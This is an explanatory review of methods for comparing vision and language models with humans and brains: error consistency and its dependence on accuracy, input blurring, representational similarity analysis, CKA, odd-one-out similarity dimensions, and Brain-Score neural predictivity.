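Imagen, which Google trained to generate pictures from text, for a time had the highest κ on model-vs-human. Researchers can also use such a model to label pictures. In 2023 Priyank Jaini and colleagues reported that Imagen reached a κ of 0.31 with people and went by shape on 99% of cue conflicts. They suggested that its generative training, or the noise that this training involves, might explain the results. The findings are relevant to the open question of whether the brain also uses a generative model of the world to recognise objects.

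Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, noticed that Imagen first shrinks each picture to 64 × 64 pixels, while the other models work with 224 × 224. Shrinking removes fine detail, much as blurring does. They therefore took a CLIP model that had no generative training, left its weights unchanged, and gave it pictures with fine detail removed, although the people in the comparison had seen the sharp versions.

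| | κ with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| CLIP model, sharp pictures | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| CLIP model, shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| CLIP model, blurred | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| CLIP model, learned filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Shrinking the pictures was enough to raise the CLIP model's error consistency with humans (κ) above Imagen's. Blurring them worked better, with κ peaking at a blur width of 2.5 pixels and falling with stronger blur. Wolff and colleagues found gains for nearly all the models they tried and on all the types of distortion.

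These experiments weaken the claim that generative training made Imagen human-like, but do not quite refute it. They show that degrading the input of other models is enough to give them a score as high as Imagen's, but they do not test Imagen with sharper input. Generative training might still have contributed to Imagen's score, though there is no longer a reason to think it must have.

The blur's implications for the CLIP model are less clear. Wolff and colleagues think the blur supplies a stage of human vision that the model lacks. The optics of the eye blur every image, and the first stages of neural processing remove more detail, especially when the image appears only briefly. Vision scientists describe the combined effect with the contrast sensitivity function, which gives a person's sensitivity to stripes of different widths. If the participants' brains worked with a degraded picture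 and the CLIP model did not, the original comparison was unfair to the model, and the blur corrects this.

On a less generous reading, the score rose without any change to the classifier, since the CLIP model still gives the same answer for a sharp photograph. The rise of 0.09 is larger than the difference between Imagen and the CLIP model tested on sharp pictures, and it came from a single setting chosen on the benchmark itself. The rise in shape bias also needs careful interpretation, because a model must rely mostly on shape when most of the texture has been removed. This does not show which cue it would rely on more if both were available.

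Blurring must have changed which pictures the CLIP model got wrong, making its errors more like people's. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human level, and equal accuracy allows a higher κ. But if the model had lost those six points through random errors, κ would have fallen to roughly 0.24 (treating the benchmark's averages as one experiment). Removing information does not always raise κ. When Wolff and colleagues removed the coarse structure and kept the fine detail, accuracy collapsed and κ was low.

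The best evidence for the generous reading comes from a filter that was not fitted to the benchmark. Wolff and colleagues took the contrast sensitivity function from measurements published in 1979, calculated its form for a 200-millisecond glimpse, and filtered the images with it. This gave a κ of 0.365, statistically indistinguishable from that of the best blur. The blur closest to this function also has a width of about 2.5 pixels.

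The learned filter adds little to this. Its κ of 0.38 is the highest of any model in the table, but the filter had 12,544 adjustable parameters, and Wolff and colleagues fitted it to all of the benchmark's images (fewer than 12,000) with none held out for testing. They penalised complicated filters to limit overfitting, but it could still easily account for the last 0.01 of κ. The filter does support the choice of a blur, because the fitting could have kept any frequencies and kept mainly the low ones.

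The two readings predict different results for longer viewing. With more time, human vision becomes most sensitive to stripes of medium width, so if the filter works because it imitates the eye, the best filter should change too. Wolff and colleagues did not test this. They point out that people given longer would make few errors, many of them lapses of attention, and would start to move their eyes around the picture.

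For now, the generous reading seems right about brief glimpses, which implies that part of the low κ between people and networks in older results came from the input to the classifier rather than how the classifier processed it. But the less generous reading is right about the model people use, which receives sharp pictures. The blurred system and the original have different decision rules, and only the blurred system got the higher score.

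### When models are more accurate than people

Because κ depends on accuracy, a model cannot get the highest possible scores for both accuracy and κ on model-vs-human. Wolff and colleagues calculated the best possible combinations of the two. For each condition, they found the pattern of right and wrong answers that would agree best with the participants' actual results. If a model gets 100 images right, for example, the best pattern is roughly the one in which those are the 100 images that the most participants got right. (The exact calculation weights participants slightly differently according to their accuracy.) Trying every possible number of right answers gives the maximum κ for that condition.

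Averaged over the benchmark, the highest κ a model can reach is 0.674, and only at an accuracy of 67%. This is well above the 0.43 that people reach with one another, because the ideal model follows the majority. As accuracy rises beyond 67%, the highest possible κ falls, reaching 0 as accuracy nears 100%. Among the CLIP models that Wolff and colleagues tested, κ tended to be highest for those about as accurate as people.

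The highest possible κ falls steeply as a model's accuracy nears 100%. Compared with a person who gets 72% of the images right, a model with 95% accuracy can have a κ of at most 0.24, which is lower than the CLIP model's κ on sharp images.

This was a minor problem while models were worse than people on distorted pictures, but *LAION-C* (2025) shows that it no longer is. It points out that blur and similar defects are common on the web, so the older distortions are no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on billions of web images. The best models match or outperform people even on the new, harder distortions it introduces. It concludes that higher accuracy, which used to bring models closer to people, now takes them further away.

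A model that correctly labels pictures that people mislabel has a different decision rule from theirs, but it may not have a different strategy. Wolff and colleagues' claim that a machine with superhuman accuracy is bound to use features that people do not use seems too strong. Someone who looked at the same pictures for two seconds would also outscore the participants, and κ would be low for that person too. A very accurate model might be using features that people don't use, or it might be doing what people do with sharper input and less noise. κ can't be used to distinguish these possibilities, because too few errors are left to compare.

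As Klein and colleagues note, *LAION-C* reports κ without confidence intervals. A more extreme case is the mental rotation model in *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*. It was right on 96% of trials, and its κ was 0.01 with one group of people and 0.08 with another. Unless the people were about as accurate as the model, κ could hardly have been high.

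Researchers who want to compare such models' errors with people's have to make the models err. They can look for pictures on which the model fails as often as people do, or they can handicap the model, as the blur does. Selecting pictures this way restricts the comparison to unusual ones, while handicapping the model means testing a version that nobody deploys. Researchers can instead treat the difference in accuracy as the finding and examine which pictures it occurs on.

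### Pixels and symbols

The blur experiment suggests that a model's likeness to people depends partly on the input it receives. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Pixels over Symbols* for tasks involving memory and decisions. In the simplest tasks, a person sees two pictures one after the other and judges whether the objects match in category, identity or position. Harder versions interleave two such judgements, or use the answer to the first to determine what the second is about. Twenty people took part in each of 12 tasks.

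Psychologists usually model such tasks with networks that receive symbols instead of pictures. Bai and colleagues trained some networks on symbols and others on pictures. The symbol networks received a code for the object's category, identity and position, and numbers for its size and rotation. The picture networks received the photograph after it had been processed by a vision network already trained on a large collection of images.

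For their main measure, Bai and colleagues estimate the probability that people get each trial right, do the same for the model, and correlate the two sets of probabilities. The results correlated closely with κ. The picture networks scored 0.199 higher than the symbol networks on average (95% interval 0.170 to 0.229), and higher in all 18 task conditions. Accuracy can't explain this difference, because the researchers took the symbol networks from a stage of training when their accuracy was close to the picture networks'.

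They then swapped the networks' recurrent cores, which carry information from one picture to the next. When they froze a core that had learned from symbols and retrained only the connections into and out of it on pictures, the correlation with people was 0.446, compared with 0.452 for a network that had learned from pictures throughout. In the reverse swap, a core that had learned from pictures reached only 0.138 with symbols as input, hardly more than an untrained core (0.126).

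Bai and colleagues plausibly attribute the result to the codes, which make every object equally different from every other. One car should therefore be no harder than another for a symbol network, whereas people's errors depend on the particular picture. A model can't reproduce errors caused by details it never receives, which makes the result less surprising. Making the symbols harder to read with random noise reduced the correlation to zero, presumably because the trials it made harder were not the ones people found hard. The gap was not explained by some pictures being hard to tell apart, at least not by that alone, since it changed by at most 0.019 when Bai and colleagues removed a measure of this from both sets of responses.

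It remains unclear which property of the picture input is responsible for the benefit. The picture networks had a pretrained vision network, which the symbol networks lacked, and they hardly learned the tasks when that vision network was untrained. The benefit might therefore come from the vision network's earlier training rather than from pictures as such. Even the best model accounted for only 64% of the consistency between people.

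Bai and colleagues also gave the tasks to vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, without training them specially for the tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than people overall, but the vision-language models matched the pattern of people's responses less well than most of the small picture networks did. Of the vision-language models, Gemini was the least like people in judging categories and the most like them in judging positions.

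### Language and multimodal models

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so it is worth checking that a model repeats its errors before comparing them with people's. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) gave six vision-language models, including GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, the same 300 puzzles three times. In each puzzle, the model had to follow paths through a picture and report a sequence of eight colours. The κ between two runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When both runs failed on a puzzle, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42% to 74% of cases, even though a great many wrong sequences were possible. The errors therefore depend largely on the model and the puzzle. The study did not compare them with people's errors, but it shows that they are stable enough for such a comparison.

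Most comparisons of these models with people are by type of error, not item by item. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) examined a decade of models that describe scenes in words. Models' descriptions were least like a person's when they missed, misidentified or invented an object. The only type of error that still stood out in recent multimodal models was that they sometimes based their description on different parts of the picture from the ones people use. This difference may not show in an accurate description, or in κ if the answer happens to be right.

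*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorted wrong answers to reasoning tasks into categories. People got about 60% of the tasks right on a single attempt, which left enough errors to compare. The distribution of errors across categories was similar for people and language models. However, people's errors also depended on order, and this effect was weaker and less consistent in the models. Similarity in error categories is a fairly weak kind of agreement, like class-level error similarity, because people and models can make the same kinds of mistake on different tasks.

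Fewer studies check whether agreement between human and model errors extends to items left out of the fitting. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) does so by comparing a deliberately damaged vision-language model with people who have lost some of their language. It finds a modest correlation of 0.30 between predicted and actual difficulty.

Some human judgements have no right answer, so people and models can be compared only on their choices, not their errors. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) tested language models on two-way choices about invented words. In its first experiment, the models agreed with individual participants on between 48.5% and 58.8% of the choices, where guessing would give 50%. fastText, an older and far simpler system that represents a word partly by the fragments it contains, agreed with them on 66.3%. None of the language models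 reached that level even when asked to answer as a native speaker of Italian, the participants' language, a condition included in the range above.

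## Comparing internal representations with human similarity judgements

Researchers can learn little from the errors of a model that makes very few, but they can compare its representations with a person's even for pictures it labels correctly. Matching a network's activity directly to a person's is difficult. One layer of a network may have 4,096 units, a brain scan covers thousands of small volumes of tissue, and nobody knows which unit corresponds to which volume. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed comparing the relations between patterns of activity instead of the patterns themselves. If the patterns for a cat and a dog are similar to each other in a network, and also similar to each other in a brain, the two systems match on that pair, whatever their units are.

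### How representational similarity analysis works

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers record how two systems respond to the same stimuli. For each system, they make a table of how dissimilar its responses are to every pair of stimuli. They then correlate the two tables.

A common measure of dissimilarity is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns of activity. It is 0 if the patterns rise and fall together across the units, 1 if they are unrelated, and 2 if one is high exactly where the other is low. Tables can also come from behaviour. *We can connect the branches of systems neuroscience by analyzing representational similarity*, from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit, suggests using direct judgements of dissimilarity, how often people confuse two things, or how long they take to choose.

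Suppose the stimuli are pictures of a cat, a dog, a car and a truck. There are six pairs. People rate the dissimilarity of each pair, and the researchers calculate the model's dissimilarities from its activity. (The last column belongs to another model, described below.)

| Pair | People | Model | Fur-and-wheels model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat–dog | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Cat–car | 7 | 5 | 5.1 |
| Cat–truck | 9 | 8 | 6.1 |
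| Dog–car | 8 | 6 | 5.8 |
| Dog–truck | 10 | 9 | 6.7 |
| Car–truck | 3 | 1 | 1.0 |

People's ratings and the model's activity are on different scales, so it makes sense to compare only the order of the pairs. People find the cat and dog the most similar pair and the car and truck the next most similar, while the model has these two the other way round. The remaining four pairs are in the same order. The rank correlation is

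ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. Two pairs differ by one rank each, so ρ is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94.

The fur-and-wheels model gives each picture two scores, one for how much fur it shows and one for how much wheel. The cat scores 1 for fur and the dog 3, the car scores 5 for wheels and the truck 6, and all the other scores are 0. The dissimilarity between two pictures is the straight-line distance between their scores, so for the cat and the car it is √(1² + 5²), or 5.1. The dissimilarities differ from the first model's but are in the same order, so this model's rank correlation with people's judgements is also 0.94.

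A fifth picture shows a boat, which has neither fur nor wheels. The fur-and-wheels model places it at a distance of 1 from the cat and 5 from the car, but most people would group it with the car. The model's agreement with people on the first four pictures was therefore superficial, though the tables for those pictures could not have shown this.

### What its proponents claim

Kriegeskorte and colleagues presented RSA as a way to connect measurements of brain activity, studies of behaviour and computational models, which had been hard to relate. They wrote that the tables characterise the information that a representation carries. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, wrote that a table shows which differences between stimuli a representation emphasises and which it plays down. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*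 states more exactly that, after a correction for noise, the table captures all the information that any weighted sum of the neurons' activity could extract.

These claims are compatible with the example. The models' tables show that both separate animals from vehicles, but not that they use different properties of the pictures to do so.

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* also claims that conclusions from RSA can generalise. Its statistical tests treat the stimuli as a sample, as surveys treat respondents, so a result can extend to the population that the stimuli came from. This is an advantage over results that hold only for one set of pictures, but the generalisation covers only new pictures of the same kind, such as more cats and trucks, and not inputs that differ systematically from the sample.

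### Centred kernel alignment and Procrustes distance

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares two tables, but usually fills them with similarities. In its simplest form, the similarity of two pictures is the dot product of their activity patterns, found by multiplying the patterns unit by unit and adding up the results. After subtracting the average of each row and column from both tables, CKA is

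Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where K and L are the adjusted tables and each sum runs over all their entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Procrustes distance compares two sets of patterns directly. Researchers typically centre both sets on zero and scale them to the same overall size. They then rotate or reflect one set to fit the other as closely as possible, and measure the gap that remains. A distance of 0 means that the aligned sets coincide.

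Both measures stay the same when the patterns are rotated, which mixes the units' activities but leaves every distance between patterns unchanged. They also stay the same if the units are renumbered, all activity is multiplied by one number, or the same pattern is added to every response. For RSA, the changes that affect the score depend on how dissimilarity is measured. With straight-line distances and a rank correlation, the score is unaffected by rotations and any other change that keeps the pairs of patterns in the same order of distance. With 1 minus the correlation, doubling the activity for a single picture doesn't affect the score, but some rotations do.

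Stretching one feature relative to the others affects all three measures. Multiplying the fur-and-wheels model's fur scores by ten would lower its rank correlation with people from 0.94 to 0.54, although a later stage of the model could undo the change by dividing by ten. The measures therefore respond mostly to the features that account for most of the activity. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that two networks computing the same hard kind of feature can look less similar to each other than to a network computing only easy features.

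### Odd-one-out choices

Rating every pair of pictures takes too long for large collections, and people may use a rating scale in different ways. Researchers can instead show people three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. Someone who sees a cat, a dog and a car and picks the car has judged the cat and the dog to be the most similar pair. If a wolf replaced the car, the cat might be the odd one out, so researchers define the similarity of two pictures as the probability, across many different third pictures, that people keep the two together.

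The largest such dataset uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 objects, and contains 4.7 million choices. These cover only a small fraction of the more than one billion possible triplets, and each of the 1.7 million pairs of objects came up only about eight times on average. To estimate the similarity of every pair, researchers fit a model to the choices. The model gives every object a score on each of a limited number of dimensions, and the similarity s of two objects is the dot product of their scores. The predicted probability that people keep a pair together is e^s for that pair, divided by the sum of e^s for all three pairs in the triplet. If s is 3 for the cat and dog and 1 for each of the other two pairs, the predicted probability that people pick the car as the odd one out is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7 + 2.7), or 79%.

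The scores cannot be negative, and the fitting method favours scores of zero, so a few dimensions are enough to describe each object. This makes it easier to give the dimensions names, such as "food-related" or "round".

### VGG-16 and people

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied the same procedure to VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier from 2014 that neuroscientists often use as a model of vision. For each triplet, they found the two pictures whose activity in the layer before the network's output had the largest dot product, and counted the third as the network's odd one out. They collected 20 million choices, using 13 photographs of each object. Fitting these choices gave 70 dimensions for the network, compared with 68 for people.

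The human and network similarity tables correlated at 0.55, so each accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. Noise in the human choices probably explains little of the rest, since the 68 human dimensions captured 91% of the variation that could be explained despite that noise.

A correlation of 0.55 could come from a few dimensions that match very well or from many that match loosely. To find out which, Mahner and colleagues paired each human dimension with the network dimension that correlated with it most. Correlations reached 0.80 for the best pairs and declined gradually across the rest. It took 40 of the network's dimensions to reach 95% of the explained variance in the human table, so the agreement was spread across many dimensions.

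But people and the network relied on different kinds of dimension. Two raters, who did not know which dimensions came from people, classified each one as visual (such as "green"), semantic (such as "technology-related"), mixed or unclear. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while many of the network's were visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. It was weaker in CLIP, which learns from captions as well as pictures.

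Even the dimensions that matched well differed in detail. On one dimension related to animals, people's scores were high for animals in general, but the network's scores were very low for some animals and high for things such as cages and mesh, perhaps because these often appear in photographs of animals. A dimension for string also included other thin, curved objects.

Mahner and colleagues had already checked the network's dimensions with three standard methods. They highlighted the parts of a picture that a dimension depended on, generated pictures that would score highly on it, and altered colours, shapes and backgrounds to see how the scores changed. All three largely supported the names people had given the dimensions. The differences appeared only in the direct comparison with people, so a convincing interpretation based on the network alone is weak evidence that the network shares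 the human concept.

To find out which dimensions the choices depended on, they then removed one dimension at a time for 10 million triplets and measured how much the predicted choice changed. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people, even more than expected from how many there were, while visual and mixed dimensions mattered most for VGG-16. People and VGG-16 made the same choice for a sizeable share of the triplets, even though their underlying representations differed strongly.

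A system that judges by appearance and one that judges by meaning can agree on tested cases but differ on untested ones. Asked to pick the odd one out from an orange, a tangerine and a car, both pick the car. Given an orange, a banana and a round orange lampshade, the first may pick the banana and the second the lampshade. A test made up mostly of triplets like the first would overstate how far the two systems agree.

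Both sets of dimensions summarise choices, and nobody observed the process by which people made theirs, so the results don't establish that people recognise objects by meaning while networks use appearance. People may think about what objects are for when they have time to compare three pictures, but rely more on appearance when they recognise something at a glance. Mahner and colleagues leave this possibility open. They do show that VGG-16 is a poor model of the judgements people make in this task, and that a single correlation can hide the reason.

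### Similarity already present in the pictures

The score also depends on the stimuli. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) scrambled two copies of an image classifier by adding large random numbers to all their parameters. In the first layer, CKA was 0.99 between the two scrambled networks but only 0.95 between the original network and a copy with some further training, even though the second pair should have much more in common.

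Similar pictures tend to produce similar activity in early layers, almost regardless of a network's parameters. Two photographs of a blue sky, for example, have nearly the same pixels, so the early layers of almost any network respond to them similarly. The similarity tables of the two scrambled networks agree because both resemble the table computed from the raw pictures.

To correct for this, Cui and colleagues calculate that table too, subtract the part it predicts from each network's table, and compare what is left. After this correction, CKA fell to 0.43 for the scrambled networks and 0.72 for the related ones, which puts the pairs in the right order. However, 0.43 is still high for two networks with random parameters.

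The correction works mainly in early layers. Cui and colleagues compared 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with one trained on ImageNet, and counted how many of these pairs scored as more similar than random networks. In the fourth of the network's eight blocks of layers, every pair did with corrected CKA. With ordinary CKA, none or 28% did, depending on how the experimenters made the random networks. From the fifth block onwards, at most 4% did with corrected CKA. Cui and colleagues suspect that the late layers really differ, because the two collections contain different classes of object. They also mention that simple subtraction may not fully remove the influence of the pictures in late layers.

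This limits the correction's value for comparisons with people, which often use late layers, as the VGG-16 study did. The correction may also remove real agreement, such as when people and a network both treat two pictures as similar because the pictures are green.

Cui and colleagues also tested whether networks with similar representations perform similarly on OOD inputs. They trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting values, and compared each with the one that did best on distorted pictures. The rank correlation between the dissimilarity of representations on ordinary pictures and the gap in accuracy on distorted ones was 0.139 with ordinary CKA and 0.145 with the correction. The correction hardly helped, though the networks were so alike that there may have been little to predict.

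### Features that go together

Two systems that use different features can also produce similar tables if those features vary together in the stimuli. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this a mimic effect. For example, one system might respond only to how glossy an object is and another only to its shape. Balloons and light bulbs are glossy and round, and dogs are neither, so the two systems would produce similar tables for pictures of these objects.

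To show that this can happen in real networks, the experimenters added a single pixel to each CIFAR-10 picture, whose position gave away the category. Networks trained on these pictures learned to use only the pixel. They labelled pictures perfectly when it was there and were near chance when it was not. For one set of networks, the experimenters arranged the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them mirrored the dissimilarities between categories in a normally trained network. On pictures with the pixel, the RSA score between these networks and the normal network was about as high as between two normal networks. The score was much lower when the positions were unrelated to those dissimilarities.

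Dujmović and colleagues repeated the experiment with recordings from the IT area of monkeys, using a small white patch instead of a pixel. Networks that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' table as well as a network trained on natural photographs did.

In these experiments, the pixel positions copied a table that the experimenters already had, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Their last experiment needed no such table because it placed the pixels according to a hierarchy of categories, with animals and humans nearer to each other than to inanimate objects, and faces nearer to other faces than to bodies. The resulting networks matched recordings from human IT as well as a normally trained network did, while randomly placed pixels gave a lower score.

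Many features of natural pictures follow a hierarchy like this. Cats and dogs are more alike than cats and ships in shape, colour and texture, so a system that uses any one of these features will produce a table that looks somewhat like the human one. In the example with four pictures, a model that ranks pairs from the same category (animals or vehicles) as more similar than pairs from different categories, but orders the pairs within each of those two groups at random, has an average rank correlation of 0.69 with people.

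Dujmović and colleagues conclude at one point that mistaken inferences from high RSA scores are "not just possible but also probable". Their experiments support "possible" better than "probable". The monkeys and people saw pictures without the added pixels or patches, while the networks that scored well saw pictures with them. The networks scored low when given the unaltered pictures. Dujmović and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether features that vary together explain the scores in earlier studies.

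One reply is that a representation is just a pattern of similarities, so two systems with the same similarity table have the same representation, even if one responds to gloss and the other to shape. This view still has to specify which stimuli count, because the table changes with the stimuli. A set that included matt balls and glossy boxes would give the two systems different tables.

The obvious remedy is to choose pictures that separate the correlated features, as cue-conflict pictures do for shape and texture. Dujmović and colleagues recommend such experiments, along with more varied sets of pictures and several measures. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), they again ask for studies that manipulate images for theoretical reasons. This works well for features that somebody has thought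 of, but natural photographs have a vast number of features, and Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that removes the influence of unknown ones. In *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, Grujičić (2024) similarly argues that RSA cannot settle whether a network recognises objects by the mechanism that brains use.

### Symmetries in the stimuli

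The stimuli can also make a score too low. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, show this with four neurons that encode the direction of an arrow. Each neuron has a preferred direction, 90° from the next. It responds most strongly to an arrow in that direction, less as the arrow turns away, and not at all beyond 90°. The preferred directions could be 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, or 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. Both sets are enough to identify the arrow's direction exactly, and if all directions are equally common, there is no reason to prefer either set.

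Suppose a researcher tests both versions with arrows at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. In the first version, each arrow activates a different neuron, so all pairs of arrows are equally dissimilar. In the second, each arrow activates two neurons and shares one with each neighbouring arrow, so arrows 90° apart are more alike than opposite ones. CKA between the two versions is 0.82 instead of 1, although they do the same job equally well. RSA gives no score, because a correlation is undefined when all the dissimilarities in one table are equal.

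Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect in networks that learned their own codes. They trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce rotated versions of a single image. The more two networks' preferred angles differed, the lower their CKA (a correlation of −0.91), but this difference had no clear relation to how well a network reproduced the images.

The effect shrinks quickly with more neurons. In the example with arrows, the similarity between two arrows 90° apart can vary by 0.5 with four neurons, 0.10 with eight and 0.02 with sixteen, if each neuron still responds to half of all directions. But larger networks can still show the effect. In some of the simulations, training brought it back by making 15 neurons settle on only four directions, or by silencing all but four of them.

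A measure that ignores the symmetry would solve the problem, but designing one generally requires knowing the symmetries of the stimuli, which is easy for arrows and much harder for photographs. Subtracting the similarity between the inputs, as Cui and colleagues do, does not solve the problem in general. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also point out that researchers sometimes want to know the difference between two such codes.

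It is unclear how much this affects comparisons with people. The two codes are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike, and everyday vision is not such a task because most objects have a usual way up. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found that rotation changed the tables of three standard vision networks, but they did not show that the different versions were equivalent for recognising objects.

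Their mathematics also implies that if two codes related by a symmetry have equal tables for every possible pair of stimuli, one code must be a rotation of the other. Equal tables for a finite set of stimuli do not guarantee this on their own. They would if the response to every untested stimulus were a weighted mix of the responses to the tested ones, with the same weights in both codes, but the tables cannot confirm this because they cover only the tested stimuli.

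## Predicting brain recordings as a test of models

Neural predictivity fits a combination of a network's units to each neuron, then tests how well that combination predicts the neuron's responses to pictures left out of the fitting. RSA compares the network with the brain without matching units to neurons.

The method became popular soon after AlexNet, when Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks trained only to recognise objects were good at predicting the responses of neurons in the IT area of monkeys. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) recount in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that these networks did better than one trained directly to predict the neurons' responses. The finding suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped the visual system, and raised hopes that better engineering would yield better models of the brain as a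 by-product.

### From pictures to a score

*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) describes recordings from monkeys that looked at 2,560 pictures for 100 milliseconds each. Every picture showed one object pasted at random onto a natural background. Electrodes recorded activity at 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. A site's response was its average activity between 70 and 170 milliseconds after a picture appeared.

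They then gave the same pictures to a network, took the activity of one layer, and modelled the response of each site (a neuron, for short) as a weighted sum:

response ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ,

where the x's describe the layer's activity and the w's are weights that the researchers fit separately for every neuron. A layer may have more units than there are pictures, and then many sets of weights fit perfectly but predict badly. Kubilius and colleagues therefore compressed each layer to 1,000 dimensions and used partial least squares, a form of regression that here predicted each neuron from only 25 combinations of those dimensions.

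The weights were fitted on 90% of the pictures and used to predict the responses to the other 10%. This was repeated ten times so that each picture was left out once. A network's score for a brain area is the median, across neurons, of the correlation between predicted and actual responses, based on the layer that predicts that area best.

Neurons are noisy, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of two consistencies. Internal consistency is how well a neuron's responses in one half of the repeats match those in the other half. Mapping consistency is how well the predictions match when researchers fit the weights to each half separately. If the raw correlation is 0.45 and the two consistencies are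 0.64 and 0.81, the corrected score is 0.45 / √(0.64 × 0.81), or about 0.63.

Stretching one feature relative to the others changes an RSA score, but a regression can compensate by shrinking that feature's weight, because its weights are fitted. In practice, though, the compression favours whatever accounts for most of the activity, so strongly represented features keep some advantage. *Representation Biases* warns that this could distort comparisons with brains.

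### How Brain-Score combines its tests

Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) based their case for Brain-Score on the assumption that the networks functionally most similar to the brain would also contain the mechanisms most like the brain's.

The 2019 version averaged four scores. Two were neural predictivity for V4 and IT, and the third compared a network's behaviour with people's. In the behavioural test, 1,472 people briefly saw pictures and chose which of two objects they had seen. Kubilius and colleagues calculated how hard each picture was for each pair of options, then subtracted the average for the pair to leave only the differences between individual pictures. They trained a new classifier on the network's activity, repeated the calculation for the network, and correlated the two sets of results.

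The fourth score, for timing, compared how long it took before a classifier could read an object's category from the activity in IT. A network without recurrence has no such time course, so it scored 0. CORnet-S, whose errors were no more like people's than ResNet-50's, led the ranking with an average of 0.471. It scored 0.25 on timing, so its average on the other three tests must have been about 0.54. A network without recurrence that equalled it on those three would have averaged only 0.41, so part of CORnet-S's lead came from a test on which such networks could only score 0. CORnet-S was still among the top models without that test, but its designers had tried hundreds of architectures and stopped training when Brain-Score was highest, which probably inflated its score a little.

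Kubilius and colleagues also checked whether the scores depended on their particular data. Across models other than CORnet-S, the IT scores correlated at 0.87 with scores from new monkeys that saw some of the same pictures. With new monkeys and very different pictures, the correlation was 0.57. The researchers describe both correlations as strong, but the first accounts for 76% of the variation between models and the second for only 32%. The ranking of the networks therefore seems to depend more on the pictures than on the monkeys.

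Brain-Score now covers language as well as vision and uses dozens of datasets, according to the *brain score* page of MIT Quest, a research initiative that helps to develop the platform. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) sorts the platform's vision benchmarks into neural, behavioural and engineering ones. Brain-Score's *Integrative Benchmarks* page ranks models by their average score over all benchmarks, on the grounds that the best model of a domain should explain all the data. Schrimpf (2020) had argued for this kind of pooling because a model that must fit experiments from many laboratories has to account for a whole domain, such as vision.

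### What the scores separate

Brain-Score separates weak networks from good ones. In the 2019 comparison, accuracy and Brain-Score correlated at 0.90 among networks with less than 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Above 70% there was no significant correlation, and PNASNet, which was 82.9% accurate, ranked only 13th on Brain-Score.

Some later networks were more accurate but predicted IT worse. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, but one saw them in 256 positions and the other in 49, so the experimenters could map how strongly the neurons responded to each part of a picture. Linsley and colleagues fitted each network to some of these maps and used it to predict the map of a picture they had left out. Predictions tended to get worse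 as accuracy rose, and a network with 74.3% accuracy predicted the neurons as well as one with 84.9%.

In 2025, Linsley and colleagues extended the comparison to hundreds of networks. Up to about 70% accuracy, more accurate networks predicted IT better, and the best of them explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Above that accuracy, the trend reversed. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people on a corrected version of ImageNet, predicted IT only as well as MobileNetV3 from 2019.

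The trend lines in that paper run through the best-predicting networks at each level of accuracy. At accuracies above that of the single best predictor, such a line can only go down, so its fall is weak evidence by itself. Comparisons like the one between EVA-02 and MobileNetV3 are more informative, and Qian and colleagues found a similar trend with a different measure and different recordings. At the least, four years of progress in accuracy did not improve prediction of the brain recordings in this case.

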